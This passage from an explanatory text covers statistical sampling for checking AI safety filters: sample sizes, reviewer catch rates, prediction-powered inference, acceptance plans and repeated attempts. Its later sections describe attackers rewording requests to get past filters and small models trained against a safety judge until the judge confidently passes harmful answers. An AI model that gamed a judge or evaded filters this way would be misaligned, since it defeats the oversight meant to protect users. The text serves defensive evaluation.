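If all 299 reviewed cases are correct, the operator can be 95% confident, in the statistical sense, that the error rate is below 1%. The chance that an accepted batch is good can be much lower than 95%, because it also depends on how often the generator produces bad batches. If it produces 95 batches with 1% errors for every 5 perfect ones, about 5 of the bad batches will pass, as will all 5 perfect ones, so about half of the accepted batches will be bad.

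Reviewers can check a filter for false positives by reading fewer cases than the table suggests. To show that the filter blocks less than 0.05% of harmless requests, the operator can run it on 5,990 requests from ordinary traffic, nearly all of which are harmless, and have people read only the ones it blocks. This shortcut doesn't work for missed attacks. Showing that a filter misses less than 1% of harmful requests takes 299 harmful requests, and if one request in 10,000 is harmful, the operator would have to search about three million requests to find that many.

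The table's figures also depend on the reviewer catching every error. If the reviewer catches only 75% of errors, a 1% error rate looks like 0.75%, and the number of cases rises from 299 to 398. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 31% of errors against written rules, and at that rate the number would be 965. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) explains that epidemiologists make the same adjustment for tests that miss some infected animals. The catch rate is also uncertain. The reviewer in the earlier example found 14 of 20 planted faults, and with that reviewer the operator might need between 339 and 650 cases.

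The operator has to decide on any second sample before the reading starts and adjust the numbers to allow for it. A single error in 473 cases would also rule out a 1% error rate, so a reviewer who finds one in the first 299 might read another 174 and accept the batch if there are no more errors. But because the batch could then pass on either the first sample or the second, a batch with 1% errors would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

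### Small batches and groups of similar cases

In a small batch, each item that the reviewer reads leaves fewer unread, which reduces the sample somewhat. Suppose a batch contains 200 rules, 4 of them harmful, and a reviewer reads 20 at random. The chance of missing all four is:

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) = 65%

If 4 of the 200 rules in a batch are harmful, a reviewer who reads 20 rules at random will usually see none of the harmful ones. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer has to read 105 rules. In a very large batch where 2% of the rules are also harmful, the reviewer would have to read 149.

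Reviewers may read a harmful rule without recognising it. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives the corresponding formula for checking a consignment of animals with a test that sometimes fails. By that formula, a reviewer who recognises 75% of harmful rules has to read 141 of the 200 rules for a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful rule. If the batch contains just one, even a perfect reviewer has to read 190 for the same chance. An operator that can't tolerate a single harmful rule should therefore have people read all 200, which takes less than seven hours at two minutes each.

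Generated data raises a further problem because many samples are variations on the same original. Suppose a batch of 4,000 consists of ten paraphrases of each of 400 requests. To save time, a reviewer picks 30 requests and reads all ten versions of each. That makes 300 samples, but if a wrong label on one paraphrase usually means wrong labels on the others, the reviewer has learned much less than 300 separate samples would show. Stevenson gives the factor by which such grouping inflates the number of cases needed:

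design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of samples read from each group, and ρ measures how alike the samples in a group are, from 0 to 1. With b = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 samples give about as much information as 55 independent ones. If all of them are correct, they rule out error rates above about 5%, rather than above 1%. Drawing the 300 at random from the whole batch avoids the problem. In recorded traffic, one customer's software may send thousands of nearly identical requests, so the operator may want to limit how many samples come from each account.

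### Why rules need a test together

Suppose the operator tests each of the 200 rules separately and finds that each wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless traffic. That looks excellent, but a request has to get past all of them. If their errors are independent, so that a block by one rule makes a block by another no more or less likely, the share of harmless requests that at least one rule blocks is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ = 9.5%

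The share ranges from 0.05%, if all 200 rules block the same requests, to 10%, if no two rules ever block the same request. The true figure is probably well below 9.5%, because rules from one cycle often respond to similar attacks and so overlap, but testing the rules separately doesn't measure how much they overlap.

Testing the rules together also takes far fewer requests. To keep the total at 0.05%, independent rules could each block only about 0.00025% of harmless requests, and confirming a rate that low for a single rule would take about 1.2 million harmless requests without a block. Running the whole set on 5,990 harmless requests measures the total directly, however much the rules overlap. The software should record which rules caused each block so that reviewers know which ones to repair.

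### Choosing what to read

Reviewers should sample from the differences in a replay comparison rather than from all traffic, because a new filter treats most requests as the old one did. Suppose the phishing filter from the earlier example runs on a service with 100 million requests a day and newly blocks 62,000 of them, including 21,000 harmless ones. Reviewers who read 400 of the newly blocked requests would find about 135 harmless ones and could estimate the total to within about 3,000. A sample of 400 from the whole day's traffic would have a 92% chance of including none of the 21,000. Reviewers would also need a separate sample of the requests that only the old filter blocks.

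Rules also differ in how much traffic they affect. If 10 of the 200 rules cause 90% of all blocks, a random sample of 20 rules has about a one-in-three chance of including none of those ten. Reviewers would do better to sample blocked requests at random and examine the rule behind each one, so that a rule's chance of review grows with the number of people it affects. The operator should also set aside some time to read rules that rarely block anything but still matter a great deal, such as one that affects only a small group of patients.

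Another way to save time is to have a model label everything and let people read only the cases where it is unsure, but this can miss the model's confident mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, the probability model that Cognetti and Krishnamachari used as a filter, on 267 answers that people had labelled harmful. Jev passed 30 of them as safe with at least 93% confidence, so a reviewer who read only the uncertain cases would have missed them. Raising the confidence requirement to 99% cut these misses from 11.2% of the harmful answers to 1.9%, but then 63% of all answers needed a second look.

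Adding a second model doesn't help much. Llama Guard 3, a different safety classifier, confidently missed 15 of the same 30 answers. If the errors were independent, there would have been about 3 shared misses. In a later audit, people found 10 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. None of the language models that Lee and colleagues tried as judges, including frontier models, caught more than one of them. Ten is a small number, but the result is a good reason to have people read some of the cases that a model confidently passes.

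Reading suspicious cases is the fastest way to find errors. But errors are more common among them than in the whole batch, and reviewers can't tell from the number they find how many remain elsewhere. Klie and colleagues therefore prefer random sampling for estimating an error rate, even where software is good at finding likely mistakes.

### Many model labels and a few human ones

A method called prediction-powered inference gets more out of a random sample by combining it with a model's labels. The model labels every request, people label a random sample of the same requests, and the operator uses the difference between the two to correct the model's average:

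estimate = model's average on all requests + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

Suppose the model labels all 62,000 newly blocked requests and marks 30% of them harmless. People label a random sample of 400 and disagree with the model on 32. They mark 24 requests harmless that the model marked harmful, and 8 harmful that the model marked harmless. The model's figure is therefore too low by (24 − 8) / 400, or 4 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 34%.

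The margin of error is about 2.7 points. With the 400 human labels alone it would be 4.6 points, and people would have to label about 1,145 requests to bring it down to 2.7. Adding the model's labels therefore saves reviewers about six hours of reading. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows that such margins are valid without any assumption about the model that supplies the labels, and that more accurate models make them narrower.

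A bad model can make the estimate worse than having no model. If people disagreed with the model on 160 of the 400 requests instead of 32, with the same net difference of 4 points, the margin would grow to 6.2 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this with a weight, λ, that determines how much the model counts:

estimate = λ × (model's average on all requests) + average of (human label − λ × model label) on the sample

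Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. A good choice of λ therefore lets the operator use a model of unknown quality with little risk.

The method requires people to label the same kind of requests as the model does. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) assumes that both samples come from the same distribution. If reviewers label only the requests on which two models disagree, the correction will reflect the hardest cases and distort the estimate for the rest.

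Rare errors are a more serious difficulty. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a related test for deciding whether an error rate is below a limit. They use a small set of human labels to measure how often a model judge flags real errors and how often it flags correct cases, and convert the limit into a share of flagged cases:

flag limit = false flag rate + (catch rate − false flag rate) × error limit

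Suppose the judge catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct cases. For an error limit of 10%, the flag limit is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.10, or 13.5%. The test lowers this limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge. With 400 human labels and 10,000 model labels, a batch passes if the judge flags fewer than about 11.5% of cases, which corresponds to an error rate of about 7.7%.

For an error limit of 1%, the same calculation gives a flag limit of about 4%. But the judge flags 5% of correct cases, so even a perfect batch would usually fail. Ten thousand model labels can't fix this, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 400 human labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision for rare failures. They also derive a condition that a model judge must meet to help, and this judge doesn't meet it if the true error rate is 5%. The operator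 would do better to ignore the judge and use the 400 human labels directly. A judge that caught 95% of errors and wrongly flagged 1% of correct cases would help.

In their experiments, prediction-powered methods usually recognised good systems more often than this test did, especially with poor judges, but their test also shows the operator how good the judge is. With either method, the measurements apply only to the judge that produced them, so the operator has to repeat them after changing the model. This can cost very little if the human labels already exist. Lee and colleagues paid $0.14 to run a new version of Jev on 4,324 answers, and found that it still had 29 confident misses on the set where the old version had 30.

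### Two ways to be wrong about a batch

The zero-failure rule protects the operator from accepting a bad batch, but it can also reject many good ones. Suppose the operator wants to rule out an error rate of 1% or more, and a batch has a rate of only 0.2%. A reviewer who reads 299 samples will still find at least one error 45% of the time, and the operator will then reject the batch.

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to balance these risks. An inspector examines a random sample from a batch of goods and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. Klie and colleagues, who propose the method for labelled data, trace it to the US military's checks on the equipment it bought. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one.

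All four plans below accept a batch with 1% errors no more than 5% of the time. They differ in how often they reject a batch with 0.2% errors:

| Errors allowed in the sample | Cases to read | Time at thirty seconds each | Chance of rejecting the good batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2.5 hours | 45% |
| 1 | 473 | 3.9 hours | 24% |
| 3 | 773 | 6.4 hours | 7% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 8.7 hours | 2% |

The extra reading therefore makes the operator less likely to discard a good batch, but no less likely to accept a bad one. It is worthwhile if generating a new batch takes a day and an attack is under way in the meantime. If the generator can produce another batch in minutes, the operator might prefer the plan with the least reading, but would then have to guard against repeated attempts.

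Inspectors can also save time with sequential sampling, in which they check one case at a time and stop as soon as they have found clearly few enough errors to accept the batch or enough to reject it. Klie and colleagues simulated this on two public datasets, with a plan meant to accept batches with 1% errors and reject those with 3%. For a dataset of news sentences, 6.4% of which had errors, a fixed plan required checking 585 sentences, while a sequential plan required about 92 on average. For a dataset of film reviews with 2% errors, which is between the two limits, the fixed plan required 682 reviews and the sequential plan about 462 on average. The method therefore saves the most time when a batch is clearly good or clearly bad.

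These plans count every error equally, which doesn't suit safety filters. Labeling a recipe as harmful is a less serious error than labeling instructions for a nerve agent as harmless. An operator can allow a few minor errors and no serious ones, provided it defines both kinds before anyone reads the sample.

### Repeated attempts

A consumer's risk of 5% applies to a single decision. If a cycle submits ten equally bad batches, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is:

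1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

This happens automatically, without anyone cheating, when a cycle generates new data after every rejection and submits it again. Limiting the number of attempts helps. Sangfor's system hands a threat to a person after two failures. With a limit of two attempts, the chance in this example would be just under 10%.

A stricter standard for each attempt also helps. If the operator allows ten attempts and each has only a 0.5% chance of accepting a bad batch, the total risk of accepting one stays just under 5%. For an error rate of 1%, the zero-failure rule then requires 528 cases per attempt instead of 299. Rejected batches also need a real change before they are reviewed again. Drawing a new sample from an unchanged batch and ignoring the error found in the last one only gives the batch another chance to pass by luck.

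Tests on a fixed set of requests need fresh cases as well as a stricter limit. According to *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), a developer who reuses test data across updates can learn features of that data. This can happen even in a cycle that receives only a pass or fail result for each filter, because it keeps the changes that pass. Fresh cases prevent this but need new human labels, so the paper develops ways to reuse a small test set while limiting the chance of approving even one unacceptable update.

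A filter that stays in service for years will go through far more than ten updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this problem for software that helps diagnose patients. One of their policies limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. Each test uses up part of this allowance, and the developer gets that part back once the test falls outside the window. If the window never ended, almost none of the allowance would eventually be left, and even good updates would fail.

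The study also used a simulation to test the risk of comparing each update only with the current version. Each proposed update made one measure of accuracy 2.5 percentage points worse and another 1.25 points better, switching which measure got worse each time. Every update was within the allowed loss of 5 points, but both measures fell by 1.25 points for every two updates. A policy that compared each update only with the current version let both measures fall well below where they had started. Policies that compared each update with every version approved so far prevented this.

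The stricter policies did worse in another simulation, where the proposed updates mostly improved at first and then alternated between better and worse. Comparing only with the current version gave the best average accuracy there because it approved good updates more readily. An operator that mainly fears slowly losing old defences should still prefer the stricter comparison.

### Opponents who adapt

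Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend checking that conditions are reasonably stable before using their policies, because old data stops being informative when conditions change often. Safety filters are less likely than medical software to meet this condition, because attackers change their requests to get past a filter.

Suppose reviewers collect 299 harmful requests at random from last month's traffic, and the new filter blocks them all. The operator can be 95% confident that the filter misses less than 1% of requests like these. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, an attacker who tries 1,000 such requests at random has a 99% chance of getting at least one through. The attacker can keep using the version that worked, or publish it. The miss rate in next month's traffic could then be 30%, even though the sampling was sound. Huang and colleagues' original filter had a similar gap between its results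 on fixed attacks and on attacks that a program could keep rewriting.

Lee and colleagues measured how the misses of a judge, Jev, change when models are trained against it. They trained two small language models to write answers that Jev would rate as safe, and used other models to check which answers were harmful. When the reward was based on Jev's probability, the number of harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, by their main measure, but in most runs these answers made up a growing share of the remaining harm. When the reward depended only on whether Jev's probability of harm was below 50%, the number of confident misses rose in both runs. The trained models weren't deliberate attackers, and the checking models may have made mistakes. A miss rate measured before training did not reliably predict the rate afterwards, and the form of the reward affected whether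 it rose or fell.

Sampling remains much better evidence about over-blocking, because ordinary users don't search for wording that a filter will wrongly block. But their requests change with the news or the school year, so the operator has to draw new samples from time to time. The operator also has to watch for planted traffic like the traffic Chung and Mok used to make defences block legitimate visitors.

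Evidence about missed attacks has to come from people and software that try to get through the finished filter. Some of them should be independent of the team that built it, and some should use methods that the operator kept out of the training data. The results should include the hours, queries and money spent, and a description of the best attack found, because others will copy that attack and an average success rate would hide it.

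The zero-failure rule applies only loosely to such a test. If testers spend 1,000 hours without success, the rule gives an upper limit of about 3 successes per 1,000 hours. That limit holds only for these testers and methods, and only if the chance of success per hour stays constant. This assumption is doubtful because attackers learn as they go.

The operator therefore also needs evidence of what would happen after a successful attack. It can have testers use a working attack on the live service without warning the staff who monitor it. The testers then record how long the staff take to notice the attack and to fix the weakness. If an attack takes 50 hours to find but the staff need three weeks to notice it, the operator would probably gain more from better monitoring than from reading another thousand samples.
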